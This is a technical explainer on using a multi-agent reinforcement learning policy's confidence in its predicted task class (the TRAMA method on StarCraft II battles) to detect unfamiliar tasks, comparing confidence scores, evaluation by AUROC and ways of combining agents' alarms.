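# Detecting unfamiliar tasks from a learned policy's confidence in its task class

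## Policies, task classes and unfamiliar inputs

A policy is the function that maps an agent's observations to its actions. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, a training algorithm fits this function, usually a neural network, to experience. Some policies have an extra component that estimates which kind of task the agent is in, and they choose actions based on that estimate. The estimate is a set of probabilities over the known kinds of task. If none of these probabilities is high, the current task may be unlike anything in training, and checking for this takes little extra computation. Detecting such unfamiliar inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

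In *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a policy of this sort on small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Five agents each control one unit. In training, every team had one of four mixes drawn from three unit types (Stalkers, Zealots and Colossi), such as three Stalkers and two Zealots, or two Colossi and three Zealots. The researchers later ran the policy on teams with other mixes, including one of five Colossi. The policy had no class for such a team and no "none of these" class, so its probabilities still had to add up to one over the classes it had, and the agents' actions still depended on one of those classes.

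### One policy for several tasks

Each agent sees only its own local view of the battle, while the full state covers every unit on the field. This is called partial observation, and it means that two different tasks can look the same for a while. For example, a Stalker that sees two Zealots beside it might be on a team of three Stalkers and two Zealots, or on a team of one Colossus, two Stalkers and two Zealots. Both are trained mixes. The latest view alone isn't enough to tell them apart, so each agent's class estimate uses a running summary of everything it has observed in the battle so far.

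Na and colleagues assumed that no label identifies the task, either in training or in play. They compared this to football, where a team has to work out its opponents' strategy from what happens on the pitch. Using a separate policy for each mix would require someone to switch between them, so under this assumption one policy has to cover all the tasks. Since different mixes may call for different tactics, a good guess about the current mix is useful.

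A task class is a group of tasks that the policy treats as one kind. People can label the classes by hand, or an algorithm can find them. TRAMA, the method of Na and colleagues, clusters trajectories, which are recordings of whole episodes, and each cluster is a trajectory class. These clusters need not match human categories one to one. When TRAMA was set to find eight classes on the four-mix problem, it found two for each mix. The class predictor is the part of the policy that outputs a probability for each class from the observations so far.

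### What makes an input unfamiliar

An input is familiar if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and unfamiliar otherwise. A battle with a trained mix and the usual kind of starting formation is familiar even if that exact arrangement never occurred in training, because the training procedure could have produced it. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) describes the target of detection as situations that agents did not encounter in their training environments.

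*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), distinguishes near out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which lie close to the training data and are easy to mistake for it, from far ones. A team of one Colossus, three Stalkers and a Zealot, which shares four of its five units with a trained mix, is nearer than a team of five Colossi, which shares at most two. The notes also describe the closed-set assumption behind ordinary classifiers, which is that the listed classes are the only ones that exist. A class predictor rests on the same assumption, and an unfamiliar task can violate it.

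Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that a policy, unlike an image classifier, helps to produce its own later inputs, because every action changes what the agent observes next. A team with a familiar mix could therefore make a mistake early and end up in positions that no training battle reached.

### From raw scores to confidence

A class predictor's network first computes one raw score per class. These scores, called logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

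p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

For example, four classes might have logits of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 13.83. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Confidence is the highest probability, 53%. With four classes, it can range from 25%, when all four probabilities are equal, to almost 100%. The detector flags an input if confidence is below a threshold, so it would flag this example at a threshold of 60% but not at 50%.

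The exponential in the formula grows fast, so a modest change in one logit can change the probabilities a lot. For example, raising the top logit from 2 to 3 increases confidence from 53% to 76%. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting ten from all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. Confidence therefore measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others, not how well that class fits the input.

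Many policies also assign probabilities to actions, and a detector can use those instead. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, scored each situation by the entropy of the action probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the options. This score is related to action confidence and can differ from confidence in the task class, for example when an agent is nearly certain of the class but has two equally good moves.

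### Counting detections and false alarms

To evaluate a detector, researchers run it on inputs they already know to be familiar or unfamiliar. When unfamiliar inputs are the positives, the true-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. The unfamiliar inputs it doesn't flag are missed detections.

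Suppose, with invented numbers again, that four familiar battles get confidences of 95%, 90%, 70% and 45%, and three unfamiliar ones get 80%, 48% and 40%. The outcome depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Unfamiliar battles flagged | Familiar battles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 50% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 85% | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar input looks more suspicious than a random familiar one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The seven battles form twelve pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar battle. The unfamiliar battle has the lower confidence in nine of them, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

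Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for AUROC. If one battle in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that never flags an input is 99% accurate. AUROC does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but it measures only how well the detector ranks inputs, not how it performs at any particular threshold.

### The 2016 baseline

Flagging inputs with a low maximum softmax probability goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The method needs no extra training or examples of unfamiliar inputs, because the classifier already computes this probability. Valdenegro-Toro still lists it among the standard scores a decade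 later.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the rule on images, text and speech. In the experiments closest to the StarCraft case, they left whole categories out of training and used them as the unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on 15 of 20 newsgroup topics separated the five missing topics from the known ones with an AUROC of only 0.75, while one trained on 40 of 52 news subjects reached 0.95 for the missing twelve. The same rule can therefore be mediocre or very good on the same sort of problem, depending on the data. It did worst on inputs similar to the training data. With a system trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, it distinguished words in tweets from the training text with an AUROC of 0.80, but reached only 0.61 for words in weblogs, whose style is closer to that of newspapers.

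A detector can have a good AUROC and still perform badly at a given threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence on the noise was 91%. The AUROC was still 0.90, because confidence on real digits tended to be even higher. An alarm triggered by confidence below 50% would have missed more than 80% of the noise images, since the average could not have reached 91% if one in five had fallen below 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading as direct statements of confidence but useful when compared with the values typical of familiar inputs.

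Na and colleagues suggested using the same kind of rule on a policy's trajectory class, with a confidence threshold "such as 50%" to detect unfamiliar tasks. Their agents had made weak class predictions on some team mixes that had little in common with the trained ones. Na and colleagues based the suggestion on a few plotted episodes and reported no true-positive rate, false-positive rate or AUROC for it.

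### Unfamiliar, misclassified or about to fail

People want this kind of alarm for at least three reasons: to detect unfamiliar inputs, to detect wrong class predictions, and to predict when the policy will fail at its task. Low confidence is some evidence of all three problems, which makes them easy to confuse, but they often don't occur together.

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions as two problems, and their data show that each can occur without the other. Their digit classifier misread 1.69% of ordinary test digits, which were familiar inputs, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 86%. They also tested a speech network that labels short slices of audio. Distorting the recordings made them unfamiliar but barely raised the network's error rate, from 29.69% to 30.43%. Softmax confidence detected the distorted audio with an average AUROC of 0.80,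 while a separate module trained to tell clean audio from artificially noised audio reached 0.97.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) shows how many correct outputs a system can lose by treating unfamiliar inputs as errors. Its model locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and a monitor compares simple properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The monitor rejected every image with a medium defocus blur. It was right that these images were unfamiliar, but the model had located the runway correctly in 58% of them.

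Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, proposed the term "out-of-model-scope" detection for detecting wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs. Dario and colleagues put maximum softmax probability under that heading because any score computed from a model's output can reflect either a strange input or the model's misreading of an ordinary one, and the score alone does not show which. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly argues that an unconfident prediction does not show which distribution an input came from. The distinction also affects the choice of method. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which techniques tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did less well at catching wrong predictions.

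A policy predicts a task class as a step toward choosing an action, so whether the prediction is correct does not determine whether the policy fails. A team of five Colossi matches no trained mix, but tactics learned for a trained mix might still win the battle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) criticizes pure OOD detectors for flagging any novel situation, including those that the policy can handle. The paper's own system predicts a failure only when the observations have been unusual for some time and the policy's proposed actions are also highly uncertain. Neither signal is a measure of confidence in a task class.

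In one StarCraft test, Na and colleagues kept the four trained mixes but changed the units' starting positions to make the battles unfamiliar. The agents won 124 of the 200 test battles and lost 76, a 62% win rate compared with 71% under the training conditions. A detector that flagged all 200 battles would have had a perfect true-positive rate for unfamiliarity, but an operator who stopped the team at every alarm would have prevented 124 wins.

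## How a policy learns to name its task class

TRAMA's classes come from clustering recorded battles, so 90% confidence in class 3 refers to a numbered cluster, and its meaning depends on how the clusters were formed.

The algorithm has access to the full state of each battle during training, but each agent has only its local view during play. Researchers call this centralized training with decentralized execution. In the four-mix problem, SurComb4, the full state is a list of 130 numbers per step. Na and colleagues use the full state to produce class labels, then train a predictor to recover those labels from the local views.

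### From battle states to codebook vectors

A battle can last 200 steps, so a complete recording may hold 26,000 numbers, which makes recordings hard to compare directly. TRAMA first compresses each state with a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). An autoencoder has two networks, an encoder that compresses its input into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. In a vector-quantized autoencoder, the decoder receives only vectors from a limited list called the codebook. TRAMA's codebook has 256 vectors of four numbers each.

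For a state s, the encoder f_e outputs x = f_e(s), and the algorithm replaces x with the nearest codebook vector:

x_q = e_z, where z = argmin_j ‖x − e_j‖.

For example, a codebook might contain the three vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 3). If the encoder outputs (0.8, 0.3), the distance is 0.36 to the first vector, 1.06 to the second, and much larger to the third. The state becomes (1, 0), and the algorithm needs to store only the index 1.

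Training fits the encoder, the decoder f_d and the codebook together by minimizing

L_VQ = ‖f_d(x_q) − s‖² + λ_vq ‖sg[x] − x_q‖² + λ_commit ‖x − sg[x_q]‖².

The first term is the reconstruction error. The other two both measure the gap between the encoder's output and the codebook vector that replaced it. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats whatever is inside the brackets as fixed, so the λ_vq term moves the codebook vector toward the encoder's output, and the λ_commit term moves the encoder's output toward the codebook vector. Na and colleagues set λ_vq to 0.25 and λ_commit to 0.125. Picking the nearest vector is an abrupt step with no useful gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient back to the encoder as if the replacement had not happened.

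### Spreading the codebook over several tasks

With these terms alone, the encoder tends to use only a few of the 256 vectors. Very different states then share a vector, which makes distinct battles look alike. Na and Moon addressed this problem in *LAGMA* (2024), an earlier method that used a modified VQ-VAE to guide teams of agents toward goals. They added a coverage loss, which reserves some codebook vectors for each time step of an episode and pulls them toward the encoded states from that step.

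This works less well when the episodes come from several tasks. At step 50, a team with two Colossi and a team with none may be in very different states, and the vectors reserved for step 50 have to cover both. TRAMA therefore reserves vectors for each pair of a time step t and a class k:

L_cvr = (1 / |J(t,k)|) Σ_{j ∈ J(t,k)} ‖sg[f_e(s)] − e_j‖².

Here J(t,k) is the set of codebook positions reserved for step t of class k. The codebook is divided into equal blocks, one per class, and each block is spread over the length of the episode. With four classes, each block has 64 vectors, and in a 200-step battle each vector serves about three consecutive steps. Step 100 of a battle in class 2, for example, gets position 96, which is 64 to skip the block for class 1 plus 32 because the battle is halfway through. With eight classes, each block has only 32 vectors and each vector serves about six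 steps, so adding classes makes the codebook less precise about time.

The stop-gradient symbol surrounds the encoder's output, so the coverage loss directly moves only the codebook vectors and does not pull the encoded states of one class together. Two nearly identical states will usually get the same codebook vector even if their battles have different class labels. The labels affect how finely the codebook covers each region.

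The coverage loss needs class labels, but the labels come from clustering sequences of codebook vectors. To handle this circularity, TRAMA updates the autoencoder every 10 episodes with its current labels and reruns the clustering every 500 episodes with the improved codebook. The labels can be quite wrong without ruining the result. In a test with three team mixes, Na and colleagues divided the codebook among six classes, and the encoded states from early in the battles still formed three separate branches.

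### From whole episodes to class labels

After encoding, an episode is a sequence of codebook indices z₀, z₁, …, z_T. TRAMA adds up the corresponding vectors to get the episode's embedding:

ē = Σ_t e_{z_t}.

This reduces a whole battle to four numbers. With the invented codebook above, an episode with indices 1, 1, 2 has the embedding (2, 1), and one with indices 3, 3, 2 has the embedding (6, 7).

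A sum ignores order, so the indices 2, 1, 1 would also give (2, 1). The sum still keeps some information about timing, because the coverage loss reserves different vectors for early and late steps. The formula also doesn't divide by the number of steps, so a long battle can be far from a short one even if both teams had the same mix. This follows from the formula alone, and the effect may be small in practice.

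The next step is K-means clustering. Someone chooses the number of clusters in advance, and the algorithm places that many center points, or centroids, among the embeddings. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until little changes. The cluster number becomes the episode's class label. The algorithm isn't given the mix each episode came from. Na and colleagues assume that trajectories from the same task are more alike than trajectories from different tasks, and the labels match the tasks only to the extent that this is true.

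The clustering worked well on Na and colleagues' own problems, where the team mixes differ clearly. Clusters were less distinct on p5_vs_5, a standard StarCraft benchmark that draws each team's five units at random. The researchers attribute this to the small differences between the benchmark's tasks, since two random teams may differ by a single unit.

Trajectory classes can differ in something other than team mix. Na and colleagues also ran TRAMA on older StarCraft maps where the mix is fixed and the starting positions barely vary, and set it to find three or four classes. Those classes can only reflect slight differences in the start or in how the battle went. The embeddings cover the whole episode, including what the agents did and whether their units survived, so a class label can depend on events that have not yet happened when an agent makes its early predictions.

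### Keeping the labels stable

K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily. If the algorithm restarted from scratch every 500 episodes, it might relabel class 2 battles as class 4, even if the groups had hardly changed. A predictor trained on a mixture of old and new labels for the same battles would learn to split its probability between them, and its confidence would drop on ordinary battles.

TRAMA avoids most of this by starting each new run from the old centroids. The first run tries ten random starts. In each one, the algorithm picks one embedding at random as a centroid, then adds others with probability proportional to their squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen, which spreads the centroids out. Later runs go through K-means only once, so each centroid usually shifts a little and keeps its number.

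New episodes arrive without labels between clustering runs, so TRAMA uses a small network, the trajectory classifier, to predict their class. The classifier takes an episode's embedding and outputs a probability for each class. After every clustering run, TRAMA trains it to reproduce the new labels. Na and colleagues plotted the classifier's training loss with and without starting the clustering from the old centroids, and found that it learned the patterns more coherently with them. This would be expected if the old centroids made the labels steadier.

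These extra parts require little computation. A clustering run took at most 0.3 seconds, and a round of classifier training took 2 to 15 seconds. The autoencoder and the class predictor added about 20% overhead to each training step. Training on the three-mix problem, SurComb3, took 15 hours.

### Predicting the class from local observations

The trajectory classifier is easy to confuse with the class predictor, since both output a probability for each trajectory class. They work from different information and at different times:

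| | Trajectory classifier | Class predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The embedding of a complete episode, computed from the full state | One agent's own observations so far |
| When it runs | After an episode, during training | At every step, in training and in play |
| Labels it learns from | The latest K-means run | K-means, or the classifier for newer episodes |
| Purpose | To label new episodes | To inform the agent's actions |

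An alarm that sounds during a battle has to use the class predictor, because the classifier needs a finished episode and a view of the whole field.

The class predictor is a recurrent network, which updates its running summary with each new observation. All five agents use the same network weights, but each has its own summary. A team therefore produces five sets of probabilities at every step, which may differ.

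Training adjusts the predictor's weights, ζ, to minimize a cross-entropy loss. If k̄_b is the class label of episode b, and π_ζ(k̄_b | o, h) is the probability that the predictor gives to that label after observation o and summary h, the loss over a batch of B episodes is

L(ζ) = −(1/B) Σ_b Σ_t Σ_i log π_ζ(k̄_b | o_t^i, h_t^i),

where t runs over the time steps and i over the agents. The penalty is small when the labelled class gets a high probability and grows quickly as that probability approaches zero. Suppose an agent's probabilities are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. If the label is the first class, the penalty is 0.63. If it is the fourth, the penalty is 2.66.

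The sum includes the first moments of the battle, when an agent may be unable to tell the class. In the earlier example, a Stalker has so far seen only two Zealots beside it. Suppose it is equally likely to be on either of two trained mixes, each with its own class. If the predictor gives each class 50%, the average penalty is 0.69. If it gives one of them 99% and the other 1%, the penalty is almost zero half the time and 4.61 the other half, for an average of 2.31. Minimizing the loss therefore leads to low confidence when the observations don't reveal the class.

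Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, give the general version of this argument for a similar predictor. Each training episode pairs a task with the observations it produced. That task is an exact random sample from the posterior, the true distribution over tasks given those observations. Minimizing the average log penalty on these samples is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predictor's distribution is from the posterior. If the network is flexible enough, it can learn a close approximation of the posterior. Once the observations and actions are known, the posterior doesn't depend on which policy chose the actions, so episodes recorded with older versions of the policy remain valid training data.

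TRAMA meets these conditions only roughly, since its labels shift a little with each clustering run. More seriously, the argument covers only tasks from the training distribution. TRAMA never trains on a battle labelled "none of these", so nothing in its loss rewards low confidence on an unfamiliar team. The network may still give a low-confidence prediction for a five-Colossus team, but only as a by-product of how it generalizes from other teams.

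### From a probability to an action

At each step, the agent picks one class, k̂, and encodes it as a one-hot vector. With four classes, for example, class 2 is (0, 1, 0, 0). A small network called the trajectory-class representation model turns this vector into a learned one, g. The action network then receives g, the agent's observation, and a running summary of the battle that is separate from the predictor's. It outputs an estimated value for each of 11 possible actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, except when it explores at random during training.

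These estimates come from reinforcement learning. A mixing network combines the five agents' action values into one value for the team, Q_tot. Training reduces the squared difference between Q_tot and a target:

(r + γ max Q′_tot − Q_tot)².

The target is the reward r that the team just received plus the best estimated value at the next step, Q′_tot, discounted by a factor γ. A slowly updated copy of the networks supplies the estimate for the next step. The overall objective is

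L(θ, ζ) = L(θ) + λ_ζ L(ζ),

where L(θ) is the average of the squared difference above and θ stands for the weights of the action network, the representation model and the mixing network. The reward term shapes how the team acts on a given class, and the label term trains the predictor to name the class. A predictor can therefore be good at matching cluster labels without this helping the team, for instance if two clusters call for the same tactics.

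The one-hot step discards the predictor's confidence. Suppose the predictor gives class 2 a probability of 51% in one situation and 99% in another, and the agent settles on class 2 both times. The representation model then receives (0, 1, 0, 0) in both cases. If the action network's other inputs are also the same, the agent will do the same thing. It can't play more cautiously or scout for more information in response to an uncertain class prediction.

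It is less clear how an agent gets from the probabilities to a single class. It could take the most probable class or draw one according to the probabilities. Na and colleagues write k̂ ~ π_ζ, which normally means a random draw. But they also use ~ for the output of the representation model, which would ordinarily be a fixed function of its input, so the notation doesn't show which method they use.

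If the agent always takes the most probable class, a 51% prediction and a 99% prediction have the same effect on its behavior. With random draws based on the predicted probabilities, an agent at 51% would act on some other class about half the time, and it might switch classes from one step to the next. Confidence would then influence its behavior over a series of steps, though at any single step the action network would still receive one class with no indication of doubt. This choice doesn't affect a detector, which can read the probabilities before the one-hot step.

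### Removing parts of the method

Na and colleagues tested several of these design choices with ablations, removing or replacing one component and training again. They judged the results by mean return, the average total reward in a battle, over 32 test battles for each of four training runs. They preferred return to win rate because a policy can win often by specializing in some tasks while failing at others. The choice makes some difference, since TRAMA's advantage over competing methods was not clear in win rates.

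When Na and colleagues replaced TRAMA's coverage loss with the older version, which reserves vectors by time step only, return fell on SurComb3 and on reSurComb4, a variant of the four-mix problem. Their explanation is that spreading the codebook vectors more evenly helps group episodes of similar tasks, which gives the agents more useful labels to learn from. Their plots of a three-mix problem and of p5_vs_5 fit this explanation, since the vectors are spread more evenly under TRAMA's loss.

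They also removed the representation model and gave the one-hot vector directly to the action network. The class information still helped, but return was lower than with the learned representation, both on these problems and on two standard benchmarks with randomly drawn teams. Both designs pass on a single class, so the comparison doesn't show whether the agents would have done better with the full set of probabilities.

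The evidence for reusing the old centroids comes from the classifier's training loss and from an experiment in which the number of classes could change during training. When that number started close to its final value, the labels became coherent sooner and the agents earned a higher return.

### Choosing the number of classes

The number of classes is the main setting that TRAMA users must choose for each problem. Na and colleagues tried several values and found that performance peaked near four classes on SurComb3 and SurComb4, and near eight on p5_vs_5. The best number for SurComb3 was slightly above its three team mixes. In p5_vs_5, a team of five can be filled from three unit types in 21 ways, far more than eight, so some classes must include several mixes.

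Na and colleagues consider such merging an advantage when the tasks are alike. Two slightly different teams may need nearly the same tactics, and separate classes could push the agents toward different behavior for no reason. But with too few classes, one class could have to represent teams that need different tactics. They advise choosing enough classes to capture the variety of team mixes.

They also tried choosing the number of classes automatically on SurComb4, by comparing the silhouette scores of candidate numbers. The score is high when episodes are much closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. Starting from either two or six classes, the method settled on about the right number, but three classes scored slightly higher than four. This was because the cluster for three Stalkers and two Zealots lay close to the one for a Colossus, two Stalkers and two Zealots. These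 teams have four of their five units in common. The return was similar to that with the number fixed at four.

Whether these two mixes had one class or two made little difference to the agents' success, but it could make a large difference to a detector. A Stalker can't tell these mixes apart when it sees only two Zealots. With four classes, the predictor should then split its probability between them, and confidence may fall to around 50%. With three classes, both mixes could belong to one class, and the predictor could be almost certain of it from the first step. A threshold slightly above 50% would then trigger an alarm with four classes but not with three, even though the battle and the Stalker's view of it would be identical. The difference would come entirely from the number of classes, which Na and colleagues chose for its effect on return.

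### Classes from known labels

Clustering is unnecessary when the designer of a system knows which task each training episode came from. Humplik and colleagues argue that this is usually the case in meta-reinforcement learning, where an agent practices on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. The researcher typically designs the tasks and so already has the labels. They consider learning a good representation of the task without labels difficult and, in general, unsolved. Their agent has a separate "belief network" that learns from the labels during training and doesn't need them afterwards.

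They considered several kinds of label: a description of the task (such as the location of a goal), the task's index in the training list, a learned summary of the task, and the action that an expert on that task would take. An index is closest to TRAMA's setup, because the network then outputs one probability per known task. Real labels also make it clear whether a prediction was right, whereas TRAMA compares predictions with clusters, which may themselves have mixed up two tasks or split one.

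Known labels cause a different problem if the list contains near-duplicates. Two tasks that an agent can't tell apart would have separate indices, so its confidence would stay low on both however long it observed them. Clustering might have merged the two tasks into one class.

The two designs also differ in what the policy receives. Humplik and colleagues give their policy the activity of the belief network's second-to-last layer rather than a single chosen task. This layer holds more information than the final output, including what the network needs to compute its uncertainty. In early experiments they instead gave the policy random samples from the predicted distribution, which worked worse, though they reported no figures. If TRAMA's agents do draw their class at random, this result is a reason to suspect that doing so hurts their performance, but the comparison is loose because Humplik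 and colleagues worked with single agents on other kinds of problems.

They also chose the second-to-last layer with unfamiliar tasks in mind. They trained on 100 tasks and tested on 1,000 others, none of which has a correct index in the training list, just as a five-Colossus team has no correct class in TRAMA. A policy that receives only an index has to treat a new task as one of the old ones, but with the richer layer it can at least use signs that the task resembles several of them.

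The detector also needs the label to be a class. A belief network that predicts the coordinates of a goal has no highest class probability. The spread of the predicted coordinates could be a substitute, but for such outputs Humplik and colleagues used an approximation that treats each coordinate separately, and they expected it to overestimate the uncertainty. An alarm based on that spread would tend to flag too many familiar tasks unless its threshold were set from the values that familiar tasks produce.

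## From class probabilities to an alarm

A five-agent team in a 200-step battle produces 1,000 sets of class probabilities, but an operator needs a single yes or no. Na and colleagues suggested their 50% threshold after looking at box plots that pooled the predictions of all agents at all time steps. They gave no rule for combining those predictions while a battle is still going on. A working detector needs one, and at each time step it could do the following:

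1. Run the class predictor on each agent's observations to get that agent's logits and probabilities.
2. Reduce them to one score per agent, such as confidence.
3. Combine the agents' scores into one score for the team.
4. Combine the team's scores from recent time steps.
5. Compare the result with a threshold, and raise an alarm if it looks too unfamiliar.

### Five scores from the same logits

Confidence is one of several scores a detector can use. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested five of them in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, using policies that can hand control to an expert, and no single method was consistently best. They computed the scores from logits over actions, so the scores measure action confidence, but the formulas also work for task classes. The table applies the formulas to three invented sets of logits: A is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.0), B is (1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2),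 and C is A with 3 subtracted from every logit.

| Score | Formula | A | B | C | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability (confidence) | max p_k | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.58 | low |
| Margin | highest p − second-highest p | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.37 | low |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.11 | high |
| Maximum logit | max z_k | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | low |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(z_k) | −2.55 | −2.08 | 0.45 | high |

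At a 50% threshold on confidence, only B triggers an alarm.

Confidence doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. The margin subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest, and entropy uses the whole distribution. Suppose one Stalker's probabilities are 50%, 50%, 0% and 0%, because its view fits two trained mixes equally well, and another's are 50%, 17%, 17% and 17%. Both have a confidence of 50%. The margin is 0 for the first and 0.33 for the second, so the first looks more suspicious. Entropy is 0.69 for the first and 1.24 for the second, which makes the second look more suspicious. If agents' views often fit two familiar mixes about equally well, entropy should therefore cause fewer false alarms than the margin.

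The first three scores are computed from the probabilities, so they are the same for A and C. The maximum logit and the energy also depend on the overall level of the logits, and both rank C as the most suspicious of the three. The maximum logit uses only the leading class, while the energy uses all of them, although the largest logit usually dominates the sum. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes negative energy as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit. Negative energy and the maximum logit differ by at most log K, which is 1.39 for four classes.

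Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derived a simple relation between these scores:

log(confidence) = maximum logit + energy.

For A, this is 2.00 − 2.55 = −0.55. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower energy, so adding the two partly cancels the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, an image classifier's confidence was 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on an unfamiliar one, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

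It is uncertain whether the level of a class predictor's logits is as informative. TRAMA's cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between logits, so it does not directly fix their level. Liu and colleagues argue that training with this kind of loss still tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, because it raises the logit of the correct class. But Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that familiar and unfamiliar images often had similar average logits and differed in how far the leading logit stood above the rest. Their score, LogitGap, is the leading logit minus the average of the others. It equals 1.5 for both A and C and 0.47 for B, so it does not depend on the overall level. Confidence does not either, but it compresses all large leads into a narrow range near 100%, which LogitGap avoids.

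### What 50% means with more classes

With K classes, the lowest possible confidence is 1/K. For two classes this minimum is 50%, so a rule that flags confidence below 50% never raises an alarm.

The number of classes also matters above this minimum. If the leading logit is d above all the others, and the others are equal, confidence is e^d / (e^d + K − 1). The same lead then gives quite different values:

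| Classes | Lowest possible confidence | Confidence with a lead of 1.5 | Lead needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 0 |
| 4 | 25% | 60% | 1.10 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 39% | 1.95 |

Na and colleagues used four classes for some problems and eight for others. A lead of 1.5 would pass a 50% threshold with four classes but trigger an alarm with eight. A predictor trained on eight classes might learn larger leads, which would partly offset this.

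Rescaling confidence to (confidence − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K) makes it run from 0 to 1 for any number of classes. But a longer list of classes often contains more that resemble each other, and rescaling doesn't correct for that. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, point out that a classifier may then have low confidence on a familiar image because its exact class is hard to determine. They recommend the maximum logit instead. With ten classes of image, the two scores had almost the same AUROC, 0.901 for confidence and 0.902 for the maximum logit. With 365 types of scene, the AUROC was 0.76 for confidence and 0.86 for the maximum logit. But on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the gain was only from 0.85 to 0.87, so the number of classes isn't the whole explanation. Similar classes can cause the same problem even in a short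 list, as with the two StarCraft mixes that share four of their five units.

### Combining the agents

Suppose five agents have confidences of 97%, 95%, 48%, 45% and 40%, and the threshold is 50%. An any-agent rule raises an alarm because at least one value is below the threshold. A majority rule also raises an alarm because three of the five values are below it. A rule based on the mean does not, because the two high values bring the mean up to 65%.

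Averaging confidences can also hide disagreement. If two agents give 95% probability to class 1, two to class 2, and one to class 3, the mean confidence is 95%, although the agents favor three different classes. If the detector instead averages the probabilities for each class, with each agent's remaining 5% spread evenly over the other classes, the highest average is only 39%.

These rules produce very different false-alarm rates. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of a false alarm at a given step, independently of the others. The chance that none of the five raises a false alarm is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the any-agent rule has a false-alarm rate of 23%. The majority rule needs at least three false alarms at once, which happens only 0.12% of the time. But the majority rule also misses more unfamiliar battles. If each agent has a 40% chance of flagging such a battle, the any-agent rule detects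 92% of them and the majority rule only 32%.

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, just as additional agents do. A single agent with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of thirty independent steps has a 79% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰).

Real checks are correlated because the five agents share network weights and fight the same battle, and each agent's running summary changes only gradually between steps. If the checks were perfectly correlated, they would all give a false alarm together or not at all, and the false-alarm rate would stay at 5% for any number of agents or steps. Correlation therefore tends to bring the rate below 23% for the any-agent rule and below 79% for the thirty steps. It also weakens the majority rule, whose rate would rise from 0.12% to 5% under perfect correlation. Averaging loses much of its benefit too. The mean of five independent scores has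 a standard deviation 45% as large as a single score's, but a correlation of 0.8 between agents raises this to 92%. The false-alarm rate for a whole battle therefore has to be measured on recorded battles, because it can't be calculated from the rate for a single check.

Two robot studies have measured any-signal and all-signals rules, though with signals other than task-class confidence. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, monitored a surgical robot through two cameras, each with its own score and threshold:

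| Alarm rule | Failures detected | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera alone | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Fixed camera alone | 46.2% | 0% |
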